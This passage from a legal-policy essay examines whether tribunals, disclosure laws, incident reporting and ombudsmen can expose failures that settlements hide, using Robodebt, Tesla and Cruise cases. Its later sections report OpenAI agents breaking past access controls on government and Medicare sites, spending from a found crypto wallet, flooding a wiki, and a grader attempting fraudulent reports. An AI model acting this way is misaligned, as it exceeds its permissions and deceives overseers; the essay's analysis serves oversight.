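Poorer claimants may accept too little because they need money quickly or cannot afford a trial. Lawyers and leaders of organisations may agree to terms that the people they represent would reject. If the parties later return to court over the settlement, the judge has no findings about what happened, so may struggle to enforce or adjust the terms. Fiss's most basic objection was that the parties may make peace while an injustice remains. He thought judges had a public duty to give effect to the values in the constitution and legislation,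 even when both sides would be content with less.

Critics replied that Fiss asked too much of claimants. Andrew McThenia and Thomas Shaffer argued in *For Reconciliation* (1985) that he relied too heavily on the state as the source of justice, and that people can often do justice to each other without a judge. In *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?* (1995), Carrie Menkel-Meadow defended people's right to choose how to end their own disputes. They may want something a court cannot order, such as an apology or a new working arrangement, or reasonably prefer a compromise to the risk of losing everything.

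The evidence on British judicial review supports the critics in one respect, because claimants with solicitors usually gained from settling. Delay is also a serious problem. Naibel Benavides Leon died in 2019, and her family's case against Tesla was still on appeal in 2026. It would be unfair to make every grieving family wait that long to help the public learn about a product.

However, a forum can often rule after the claimant has received relief. The Brazilian user got the picture back before the Oversight Board ruled, and a German claimant can settle and keep the money even if the court later issues a leading decision. Such rules answer much of the objection about delay and leave the claimant free to stop taking part.

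They do not fully protect the claimant's bargaining power. In the invented example of the company with 1,000 other potential claimants, the company would pay up to 6.08 million to settle one claim and avoid a ruling. If a court had a 50% chance of ruling anyway, with the same effect, the company's maximum would fall to 3.08 million. If the court were certain to rule, it would fall to 80,000. Most claimants would lose little, because they settle for an ordinary sum anyway. A well-advised claimant could lose a great deal, though the other 1,000 people might gain.

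German industry groups objected in principle to the loss of control. The Lobbyregister's *Gesetz zur Einführung eines Leitentscheidungsverfahrens beim BGH* (2024) records the public banks' association warning of massive interference with the parties' control of their own case. The insurers' association also criticised the bill in GDV's *Stellungnahme zum Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Einführung eines Leitentscheidungsverfahrens beim BGH*. Their opposition is unsurprising, because banks and insurers are repeat players that could lose a useful way of avoiding rulings. But insurers also pay many claimants' legal costs in Germany, which gives them an interest in having legal questions resolved cheaply.

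A harder problem is that a court may get the law wrong if nobody is left to argue one side. A claimant who has settled has no reason to keep paying a lawyer, while the overseen party may still face thousands of similar cases and so have a strong reason to file a careful brief. The ruling could then favour the overseen party in all of those cases, and do more harm than if the forum had not ruled after the concession.

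A forum can reduce this risk in several ways. The Bundesgerichtshof can designate an appeal only after the other side has had time to reply, so it will usually have written arguments from both parties before either leaves the case. Voit thinks the court should also consider the arguments from other pending cases, where claimants still have something to win. The American Supreme Court often appoints an outside lawyer to defend a lower court's decision when neither party will. The Oversight Board invited public comments on the Brazilian picture and received 24.

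These substitutes work better for questions of law than for questions about how a system behaves. An outside lawyer can argue whether averaged income proves a debt without meeting anyone who received a demand. To show that software misreads a gap in someone's medical appointments, the lawyer would need the software's records, an expert to examine them and probably a claimant willing to explain the gap. A forum that wants to investigate such a fault should therefore secure the records as soon as the overseen party offers to concede, before it releases the claimant from the case.

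## Does compulsory publication or reporting reveal the failures that settlements hide?

A forum can rule on a conceded case only if the case reached it before the overseen party conceded. A legal duty to publish or report may apply even without a case, depending on what triggers it. The trigger can be a tribunal's decision, a settlement or the failure itself.

| Way out | Duty to publish decisions | Duty to disclose settlements | Duty to report failures |
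|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | No help, because there is no decision | Shows how the case ended, and perhaps the terms | Applies whatever the parties agree |
| Concession | No help | Helps only if the duty covers concessions | Applies |
| Reversing the decision | No help | Helps only if the duty covers reversals | Applies |
| Declining to appeal a loss from an unpublished tier | Makes the ruling public | No help | Applies |
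| Withholding evidence and losing by default | Shows the default but not what went wrong | No help | Applies, but depends on an honest report |
| Private arbitration | Helps only if the duty covers arbitrators | Can show each company's results | Applies |

Compulsory reporting of failures covers the most ways a company can keep them from an authoritative forum, because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. But the law has to define which failures count, and the company usually decides whether an event fits the definition.

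### Publishing tribunal decisions

Robodebt continued despite hundreds of adverse decisions, partly because the tribunal's first tier did not publish them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance social security decisions that involved significant conclusions of law or had implications for social security policy.

Parliament responded with section 113(2) of the Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024, which requires the tribunal to publish a decision, with reasons, if its president thinks it reaches an important legal conclusion or could substantially affect government policy or the way agencies work. The duty applies to more than social security decisions. Publishing other decisions remains optional.

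If this rule had existed in 2017, other people with averaged debts could probably have read and cited Terry Carney's ruling. The department could still have declined to appeal, but it would have found the reasoning harder to ignore in later cases.

The rule depends on the president recognising that a decision matters. This is easy when a tribunal member rules that a method is unlawful, but harder when the member only corrects one person's award without asking how the software reached it. The Act gives the president some help by requiring the senior members who each lead one area of the tribunal's work to look for systemic issues and pass them on.

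A settled case produces no reasoned decision that could be published. Even if publication were compulsory, an agency that conceded 95% of well-founded complaints in settlements would keep those complaints out of the published decisions.

In a 2024 speech, Kyrou, then head of the old tribunal, described how the new powers might have stopped Robodebt in March 2017. The president could have told staff to find the next case about averaging and sent it to a senior panel. The department would have had to attend, the president would have had to publish the decision, and most other members would have had to take it into account in similar cases. Kyrou acknowledged that the department could have avoided the panel's decision by offering to settle.

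The department might then have had to keep settling the cases the president chose. That would have been much harder to do quietly than losing in private, but still cheaper than abandoning the scheme.

The president must also tell ministers and agencies about systemic issues in the tribunal's caseload, and summarise this work in an annual report to parliament. "Caseload" seems to include cases that settled, so a president who noticed 50 settled appeals about the same formula could arguably report the pattern without waiting for a decision. But the tribunal would need to record what each appeal was about for the president to notice the pattern.

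### Counting settlements

The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended in 2024 that agencies report every quarter on trends in their tribunal cases, with settlement and withdrawal rates, how often the tribunal overturns decisions, and summaries of significant cases. It also recommended that agencies use these reports to set priorities for improvement and to update the head of the agency on progress. Of the four agencies the Ombudsman investigated, only Comcare already tracked and reported all the basic figures consistently.

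These reports would go to senior executives and staff, not to the public. They could help an agency that wants to find its mistakes, but they would do much less when an agency already knows a rule is faulty and prefers to keep it.

The disability insurance agency told the Ombudsman that its cases were too individual to offer much precedent. The Ombudsman accepted that this made trends harder to report, but thought that because so many cases settled, even a slightly better understanding of the causes could improve decisions considerably.

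Britain publishes how often its welfare department reverses disability benefit decisions before a hearing, but the figures don't identify the rule or the kind of evidence in dispute. A more useful record would name the rule or software version behind each decision and give the reason for the reversal. Agencies would need to avoid vague reasons such as "new evidence", which could describe almost any case.

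California requires private arbitration companies to publish data on their consumer and employment cases, including the name of the business and how each case ended. Alexander Colvin used this data in his study of employment arbitration. Without it, outsiders would have had little chance of discovering that employers that arbitrate repeatedly have an advantage.

### Laws against secret settlements

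Some American states limit secrecy when a settlement involves a danger to the public. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act of 1990 bars courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard, which includes a product, device or procedure that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. Any part of a settlement that conceals such a hazard is unenforceable. News organisations and others with a substantial interest can challenge the secrecy in court.

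In the Benavides case, the Florida plaintiffs rejected an offer from Tesla that included a non-disclosure agreement. If they had accepted, the Act might still have let them discuss Autopilot's faults, provided a judge agreed that Autopilot was a public hazard. Tesla would presumably have disputed that, so the plaintiffs would have risked another lawsuit by speaking.

The Act also doesn't require anybody to speak. A family that has received a large payment may want privacy, and a journalist can't easily challenge a secret agreement without knowing it exists. The Act doesn't help with purely financial harm either, because a Florida appeals court held in *Stivers v. Ford Motor Credit* (2000) that it did not cover economic fraud. A faulty benefit calculation or a misleading claim about self-driving would probably fall outside the Act unless somebody was physically hurt.

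There is some evidence on how often courts help keep settlements secret. In 2004, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American federal courts, reported finding sealed settlement agreements in 0.44% of about 289,000 civil cases. The original complaint was still public in 97% of the cases with sealed agreements.

This suggests that sealed court files hide few allegations. It is weak evidence about secret settlements in general, because most parties never file their agreement with a court. A public complaint contains only what the claimant knew at the start. In the Benavides case, the most important evidence came from a computer that the plaintiffs' experts examined years after the crash.

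The federal trial court in South Carolina banned sealed settlements in 2002. Judge Joseph Anderson, who had proposed the ban, later reported that it had not caused the feared increase in trials. This is some evidence against the common objection that parties won't settle without secrecy, but it is limited because parties could still sign private confidentiality agreements. In the invented settlement model, a complete ban could lead to a trial if a company expected publicity to attract many more claims.

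### Reporting the failure itself

Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), America's federal road safety agency, has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars or driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot. Companies must report a serious crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, without having to decide whether the system was to blame.

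The main AI incident laws are newer, and most of them leave more to the company's judgment.

| | NHTSA crash order | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A crash involving a death, a hospital visit, an airbag, or a pedestrian or cyclist; some lesser crashes of driverless cars | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | The same kinds of harm; a voluntary code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Certain deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, or some kinds of deception by a model | Much the same events as in California |
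| Deadline | 5 days; monthly for lesser crashes | 15 days, or sooner for deaths and the most widespread harm | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Recipient | NHTSA | National regulators | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
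| What the public sees | A record of each crash, with some redactions | Nothing automatically | Nothing automatically | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 | An annual report |
| Maximum penalty | About $28,000 a day, up to about $139 million | Member states set the penalties | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
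| In effect | June 2021; current rules from June 2025 | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force in July 2026 and postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone uses, such as assessing benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duty to report incidents involving these systems has little practical effect until those dates. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate reporting duty.

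Once the postponed rules apply, an EU agency using software like that in Joan's invented case might not be able to end the matter by paying her, because the software's supplier would still have to report a serious incident. But the supplier would first have to conclude that the refusal had seriously harmed her health or breached fundamental rights law, and that the software had probably caused this. It could easily treat one underpaid benefit as an ordinary mistake.

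SB 53 sets a higher threshold for reporting, requiring a company to report a model that deceives it to escape its controls only if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on powerful AI models, and compares how the three states handle transparency and incident reporting.

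### How crash reports survive a settlement

Most of the Tesla crashes that led to the best-known settlements happened in 2018 or 2019, before the crash order began. Johna Story and Genesis Mendoza Martinez died afterwards, in 2023. Tesla could settle with their families, but it would still have to report the crashes.

Story's case is good evidence that this matters. In October 2024, NHTSA identified four reports of Teslas crashing in sun glare, fog or other poor visibility while Full Self-Driving was on, including the crash that killed Story. The agency opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million cars, and that investigation outlasted the family's lawsuit. A court hearing only the lawsuit might never have connected the four crashes.

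A crash in San Francisco shows the order's strength and its main weakness. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

Cruise settled with the woman for a reported $8 million to $12 million, which ended her claim but not the official inquiry into what Cruise had concealed. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports to NHTSA. It later admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a further $500,000 fine.

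The penalties were small compared with the settlement. The company in the earlier invented example would pay about $6 million to avoid a damaging ruling, so a $1 million fine for failing to report would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. Losing permission to operate may be a greater threat. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, after state officials had learned of the dragging from another government agency.

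### OpenAI's 19 cases

OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehaving AI agents in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, starting with six. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that there were 19 by 16 October. The cases dated from January to 6 October, most of them from May or June.

The disclosures are useful because they describe in some detail what the agents did. One internal model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet online and spent money from it without permission. Both models had questioned in their written reasoning whether to go ahead.

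They also suggest a fault in how OpenAI checked its models. A second AI model graded the first model's answers on the hospital data task. It marked some correct and others incorrect, but did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. If a grader rewards a break-in during training, the model may learn to break in again. No individual victim could have discovered this fault in grading from outside the company.

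However, OpenAI chose which cases to publish, how to describe them and which to label "critical". It did not name the government website, so outsiders could not ask the site's owner for its version. Because OpenAI selected the cases, the reports also can't show how often agents misbehave.

OpenAI began this programme after two incidents became public. In July, its models had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German software wiki that people had almost stopped using. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within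 weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

OpenAI said it had handled the two incidents under different procedures. It had treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident and started a standard response. But it had historically treated misalignment (behaviour its developers did not want) "largely as a research question", according to its statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The label an employee gave an event could therefore affect whether outsiders heard about it.

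### The Medicare breach

The most serious publicly known delay involved Services Australia, the agency that, under an earlier name, ran Robodebt. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents the government gave to parliament. All dates are in Australian time.

- **19 June:** An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
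- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after a review that covered billions of training and evaluation runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirmed the vulnerability.

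The news reached the prime minister's office and the government's main cybersecurity and AI safety officials nine days after the email. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* on 24 September that the government had made the breach public and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had criticised OpenAI's response.

OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had identified. The email disclosed that the model had read internal files and created a small test file on the server, and reported no evidence of access to patients' records. The company sent these important details to an inbox for routine tips. A law that named a recipient for such reports would have prevented at least some of the delay inside the government.

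### Did any law require OpenAI to tell Australia?

Compulsory publication or reporting probably does not reveal the failures that settlements hide. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news service, reported from an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that companies could decide for themselves whether to notify governments of incidents like the one involving OpenAI's agent. Australia's existing data breach law puts the duty to report on the organisation that holds the personal information, and OpenAI had found no sign that its agent took any.

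SB 53 was in force, but the known facts of the breach don't fit its definitions. Nobody died or was injured, and the harm was far from catastrophic. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law had not covered OpenAI's earlier hack either. New York's law, which uses a similar definition, had not yet taken effect.

The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models is the best candidate for a rule that would reveal these failures. OpenAI had signed the voluntary code, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved. It is debatable whether this covers an unreleased model that breaks into a website outside Europe. Even if it does, the report would have gone to the EU, which would not have had to publish it.

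The wiki incident is harder to fit into the code. The Next Web pointed out that it was neither clearly a security breach nor a case of serious harm. A regulator might still want to know about the 17,000 unwanted posts as an early warning, because the same behaviour could be dangerous on a more important website.

A strict reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. OpenAI emailed Australia 83 days after the breach, and it didn't know about the breach for at least the first several weeks. If it discovered the breach on 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have brought the email forward by 26 days. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery, which passed because OpenAI had not looked.

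Under all the AI laws in the table, the reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident, or from some similar point. A company that monitors its agents badly can therefore comply while reporting very little, and a regulator can learn almost nothing from its silence. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all evaluation runs and all reinforcement learning, a type of training in which models learn from rewards. A reporting law would be much stronger if it required such monitoring.

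Australia now plans to require reports of AI breaches. In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the OpenAI Medicare breach, including one to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) carried the Reuters report of the plan, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) said that the government also intended "significant penalties". The government did not release the findings behind the recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

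OpenAI supports a reporting law. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian hearing that clear rules would mean companies no longer had to make these decisions alone, RYT9 reported. An Anthropic representative was also open to compulsory disclosure. In August, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

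This support may be sincere, but a repeat player can also benefit from helping to write the rules. A narrow legal definition would let a company say it had reported everything the law required.

### Would regulators receive too many reports?

Crash reports suggest that a clear reporting trigger can keep the number of reports manageable. In roughly the first ten months of the American order, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving more automated systems, which a small team could read in full.

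AI agents could produce far more incidents, since a developer may run billions of tests. NHTSA's approach would partly solve this problem. It wants prompt reports of serious crashes but accepts monthly reports of minor ones involving driverless cars. An AI regulator could similarly accept reports of minor incidents in batches, as long as each entry recorded the model, the task and the type of failure. Staff could then search for patterns without reading every report as it arrives.

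Regulators can also require too little reporting. Since June 2025, carmakers have not had to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing. The change keeps many minor crashes out of the reports, but some of them may have involved the same fault as a fatal crash.

A company may report more failures because it detects more of them, not because its product is more dangerous. Tesla accounted for 273 of the first 392 reported driver-assistance crashes. NHTSA warned against comparing companies on these figures, partly because many Teslas automatically send crash data to the company, while other carmakers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains. The figures also didn't show how far each company's cars had driven with the system on. A reporting law that makes careful companies look worse could discourage them from monitoring, unless it also sets a minimum standard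 of monitoring for everyone.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A report can usually be useful without identifying anyone. A tribunal can remove an applicant's name from its reasons, and NHTSA can publish a crash report without naming the victims. Anonymity is harder to protect when the facts are unusual or newspapers have already named the person, so publication may still cause some distress.

Security is a better reason for delay. Publishing details of a security flaw in a government website before anyone has fixed it could help criminals. A sensible rule would require immediate confidential notice to the website's owner and a regulator, followed by publication after the repair. The owner shouldn't have complete control over the timing either, because it may want to avoid embarrassment. The Medicare documents show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they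 were ready.

Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold some crash data from the public as trade secrets: the software version, whether the car was on a type of road the system was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Tesla has routinely done so, which lets outsiders count its crashes and see where they happened but not easily tell whether two involved the same fault. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, generally lets the public read its descriptions, so full secrecy does not seem essential to running such a business.

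Florida's law protects trade secrets only if they are not relevant to the public hazard. SB 53 gives companies more protection. It exempts incident reports from California's public records law and provides for only an anonymised summary. A Californian could learn that several incidents had happened without learning which company or model was involved.

### Who decides what counts as an incident?

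The crash order avoids much of this problem by using facts that are easy to check, such as whether an airbag inflated. Under SB 53, by contrast, someone at the company may have to judge whether a model's deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. On 6 October, one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that met the test, and the employee deciding may know that one answer would get the state involved.

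Lawmakers could write a more factual reporting trigger for AI agents. For example, a company might have to report whenever its agent gets past an access control on someone else's computer system. The Medicare breach would clearly qualify, whether or not it harmed anyone. A trigger for large numbers of unauthorised posts might cover the wiki.

Even a clear reporting trigger works only if companies report honestly and on time. In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had submitted many crash reports several months late. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. A regulator with only Tesla's reports would have trouble checking whether this was true.

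*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep records for investigators as well as file reports. The most useful records include logs of the agent's actions, documents about the system, and information about the tools it could use. These could help an investigator work out whether an incident came from the model's training, a malicious instruction it encountered, or a misunderstanding of the task.

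In the clearest examples of incomplete disclosure, somebody else had evidence. Cruise's taxi hit the woman on a public street and recorded it on video, the Florida police still had the computers from George McGee's Tesla, and the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the German wiki's edit history. An agent that misbehaves entirely within its developer's systems may leave no evidence outside the company.

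## Can reviewers who open their own inquiries find what complaints do not show?

A reviewer with own-motion powers can investigate a fault that nobody has complained about. In the invented benefit case, even if the agency paid Joan and everyone else who appealed, such a reviewer could still examine how the software treats a gap in hospital appointments. Joan's case would not need to stay open, and the agency would not need to decide that the fault was a reportable incident.

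Besides the legal power to open an inquiry, a reviewer needs the agency's records, staff to read them, and a way to make somebody respond to the findings. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 inquiry into Robodebt failed partly because the office did not use its power to demand documents.

After Robodebt, Australia gave two more bodies a role in looking for systemic faults. One is the president of the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. The other is the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that the government had defunded in 2015, the year Robodebt began.

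| | Tribunal president | Administrative Review Council | Commonwealth Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can start an inquiry | A pattern in the tribunal's own cases | A notice from the president, a report from the public, a request from the Attorney-General, or the Council's own decision | A complaint, or the Ombudsman's own decision |
| Records | Case files, and whatever the agency sends when the president writes to it | Information it asks agencies for | Documents and answers it can compel |
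| Staff | Tribunal members and registry staff, alongside their casework | Part-time members with a secretariat | A permanent office |
| Who has to respond | The agency or minister, within three months | The Attorney-General, who must put the Council's report before parliament | Nobody has to accept a recommendation, but the Ombudsman can take it to the prime minister and parliament |

### How the tribunal reports a pattern

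The tribunal finishes more than 65,000 cases a year, so its president, Justice Emilios Kyrou, cannot know which of them share a fault. In a conference paper, Kyrou (2026) calls an issue systemic if it is common to several decisions, harms the people concerned, and comes from an agency repeatedly applying the same policy, practice or reading of the law. He has asked all members and staff to look for such issues, not just the senior members whom the law requires to do so.

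A suspected pattern then goes through these steps:

1. A member or employee reports it to the president through a senior colleague.
2. The president writes to the head of the agency and invites comments.
3. If he is satisfied that the issue is systemic, he sends a notice to the agency, the minister and the Council, and publishes it.
4. The agency or minister has three months to tell the Council what it has done or plans to do.
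5. The Council decides whether to hold an inquiry. Either way, its annual report must describe the notice and the reply.

The fourth step requires an agency to respond but not to change anything. The agency could reply that it plans to do nothing, but it would know that the Council would publish a description of the reply.

### Settling a case before the panel

The senior panel that Kyrou thought could have stopped Robodebt is called the Guidance and Appeals Panel. It has two or three members, including the president or a deputy. Kyrou's *Administrative Review Tribunal (Guidance and Appeals Panel) Practice Direction 2026* (2026) sets out how cases reach it. He can refer a case on his own initiative before the tribunal decides it, but after that only a party can ask for a referral.

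In Robodebt, neither the department nor the applicants who had won would have asked, so the president would have had to wait for the next person with a debt calculated by averaging income.

Kyrou accepted in 2024 that the panel would probably have approved a settlement with that person. He answered that the president could refer the issue to the Council and alert ministers at the same time as sending the case to the panel. A settlement would end the panel's case but leave the referral in place.

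Since March 2026, the panel has been able to ask the parties why it should make an agreed order. It can use this to ask about the underlying rule, but an applicant who has been paid may withdraw. Another provision could make settlement harder to refuse. If someone loses at the tribunal and then unreasonably refuses an offer of everything they wanted, the president may treat the refusal as a reason not to send their case to the panel. A claimant who wanted a ruling for other people's benefit would have to argue that refusing the money was reasonable.

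The panel has produced little guidance so far. In April 2026, the Administrative Review Tribunal listed three guidance decisions. Two were about what Australia's disability insurance scheme pays for, and the third was about a complaint under online safety law. Sixteen other matters were pending, including one on organisations using facial recognition on the public.

### Tax refunds taken by an automated process

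Kyrou's answer about parallel referrals has been tested once in practice. Australia's tax office automatically takes people's tax refunds to repay family benefit debts. It did this about 185,000 times in 2023–24 and 156,000 times the following year. The process does not check whether the person is in hardship, or even whether they have already agreed with Services Australia to repay the debt in instalments.

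People who lost their refunds applied to the tribunal, and many wrote that they had counted on the money for school or medical costs. According to Kyrou's *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2025* (2025), the Department of Social Services argued that the tribunal could not review the decision because the tax office had made it. When the tribunal moved some cases to its tax section, the tax office argued that no law allowed a review there either. In other cases, the tax office paid the refund and the applicant withdrew.

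These cases could easily have ended without anyone connecting them. A member of the tribunal's registry staff noticed and reported the pattern, and Kyrou issued a notice in September 2025. As he had predicted, the refunds ended individual cases but did not prevent the referral. The notice also did not depend on the tribunal having power to decide the cases. A month later, the tribunal dismissed an application by a taxpayer, McNair, for lack of jurisdiction, but Accountants Daily's *Taxpayer’s fight with the ATO highlights systemic issues with automated offsets* reports that the tribunal still drew attention to the systemic issue.

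The tax office learned less from the notice than everyone else did. A senior tax official had told Kyrou that the shortcomings were significant and needed urgent attention, and that the office had been working on them since May 2024, 16 months before the notice. The notice made the problem public and set a deadline for the tax office and the Treasury to explain what they were doing about it.

The Council decided in November 2025 to hold an inquiry and confirmed the decision after receiving their replies. The terms of reference, in *ARC Recovery by the Commissioner of Taxation of Family Assistance Debts Inquiry*, cover whether the agencies share people's data lawfully and whether someone who is keeping to a repayment plan owes the whole debt at once. A refund to one applicant would not have settled these questions.

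The Council planned to report to the Attorney-General by the end of September 2026. *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026) shows that it was still developing recommendations more than ten months after the notice. By then, the government had introduced a bill to deal with parts of the problem. The inquiry may have encouraged the bill, but the tax office was already discussing changes with other agencies before Kyrou wrote to it.

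A notice still depends on enough people reaching the tribunal. If one in 10,000 of the people who lost a refund in 2024–25 had applied, the tribunal would have received about 16 applications, or one in every 4,000 of its cases, spread among many members. If the tax office had quickly refunded everyone who telephoned to complain, the registry worker might have had no applications to notice.

The Council can fill some of this gap because it does not need a notice to begin an inquiry. In September 2025, a member of the public told it that people in the disability insurance scheme had difficulty getting advocates or lawyers for tribunal cases. This is important because nearly all applications in that scheme end without a decision. *Meeting of ARC 13 February 2026* (2026) records that the Council decided not to inquire, although the report might inform its later work. The Council already had three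 inquiries under way, and the Administrative Review Council's *About the ARC* notes that all its members are part-time.

### When the tribunal was wrong

Kyrou's first notice, in December 2024, was about a department that kept applying its own reading of the law after the tribunal had rejected it. The dispute was over the youth allowance of Matthew Chaplin, who had worked casually at a grocery store about ten years earlier.

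The law counted income in the benefit fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" it. Chaplin's employer paid him weekly, and his payslips did not show which days he had worked. His working weeks began on Mondays and his benefit fortnights on Thursdays, so nobody could tell how much he had earned in each fortnight.

| Who proposed it | How to treat wages when nobody knows the days worked |
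|---|---|
| Chaplin | Ignore them |
| The department | Count them in the fortnight in which he received them |
| The tribunal | Count them in the fortnight in which he became legally entitled to them |

The tribunal's method and the department's both gave a debt of $806.16, so the department could have ended the case by giving up about $800. Instead, it asked for a second review after losing the first, and agreed with Chaplin to treat the case as a test for many others.

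The tribunal ruled in August 2024, and Chaplin appealed. The department paused most similar cases, but if people asked for a decision, it continued with their cases using its own interpretation. In *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2024* (2024), Kyrou asked whether agencies may use their own interpretation while a tribunal's still stands. He wrote that the department had acted in good faith and had kept the tribunal informed.

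The Council declined to hold an inquiry and prepared general guidance instead. Its *Statement of Position* says an agency cannot ignore a ruling on the law. An agency that disagrees can appeal, ask for the ruling to be suspended, or pause other affected cases during the appeal. Otherwise, it should apply the law as the court or tribunal has explained it.

The Council published this on 23 June 2026, six days after the High Court of Australia decided that the department had been right. In *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026), the court unanimously held that, under the law as it stood before December 2020, wages with no known earning date counted in the fortnight when the person received them.

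If the department had adopted the tribunal's reading immediately, it would have recalculated many people's debts using a method that the High Court later rejected. An overseer therefore cannot assume that an agency is hiding a fault just because it resists a tribunal, but can learn more from how it resists. In Chaplin's case, the department stated its position publicly and argued for it in court, whereas in Robodebt it accepted each loss privately and kept using the method behind those losses on other people.

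Kyrou's notice was awkward because he had sat on the three-member tribunal that decided Chaplin's case, so he was reporting an agency for not following a ruling he had helped to make. He is also a member of the Council, although he leaves the room when it discusses his notices. It would be better for someone else to decide whether to issue a notice about one of the president's own rulings.

The High Court did not approve the older method of income apportionment, which spread a person's pay across benefit periods. Agencies had used that method unlawfully for years and had known about the problem since late 2020, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 45, 2025-26* (2026). In December 2025, parliament retrospectively validated the old calculations. The accompanying scheme pays up to $600 for each eligible debt, according to Lye's *Public statement income apportionment following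 High Court decision* (2026).

The Parliament of Australia reports that about 148,000 debts potentially affected by this fault were still outstanding, and that people had fully repaid around 97% of all potentially affected debts. These figures imply roughly five million debts, with an average age of 19 years. Tribunals and the Ombudsman helped expose the method, but under parliament's solution, most people would never have their debt recalculated.

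### Ombudsmen who can and cannot start an inquiry

The Commonwealth Ombudsman has also examined software that cancelled unemployment benefits. A 2022 law change required officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling their payments for missed appointments or other unmet obligations, but the software kept cancelling payments without this step. The Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* reports that this happened to 964 people before the responsible department paused cancellations in July 2024, and to another 45 afterwards.

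The head of the department told the Ombudsman about the fault in December 2024, five months after the pause. A national welfare organisation raised concerns two days later. The Ombudsman then investigated on its own initiative and recommended a compensation scheme. By early 2026, the government had repaid 604 people a total of about $873,000, an average of roughly $1,450 each, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

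This inquiry went better than the Robodebt one, but the department supplied the number of victims. Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy group, estimates that the government unlawfully cancelled the payments of about 310,000 people between 2020 and 2024. Its estimate presumably uses a much broader definition of "unlawful" than the department's. An ombudsman that accepts an agency's description of a fault may investigate that fault thoroughly and miss a larger one.

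A single case can be enough to start an inquiry. Tse (2026) reported in *ATO under review following substantiated ‘maladministration’* that Australia's Tax Ombudsman opened a review of the tax office's internal controls in June 2026, after an independent investigation partly confirmed one taxpayer's allegations of maladministration. Less than two months later, the review concluded that the office needed to do more to guard against bias, according to Brownlee (2026) in *Tax Ombudsman releases review on ATO bias risk*. The tax office could have compensated that taxpayer without ending the review.

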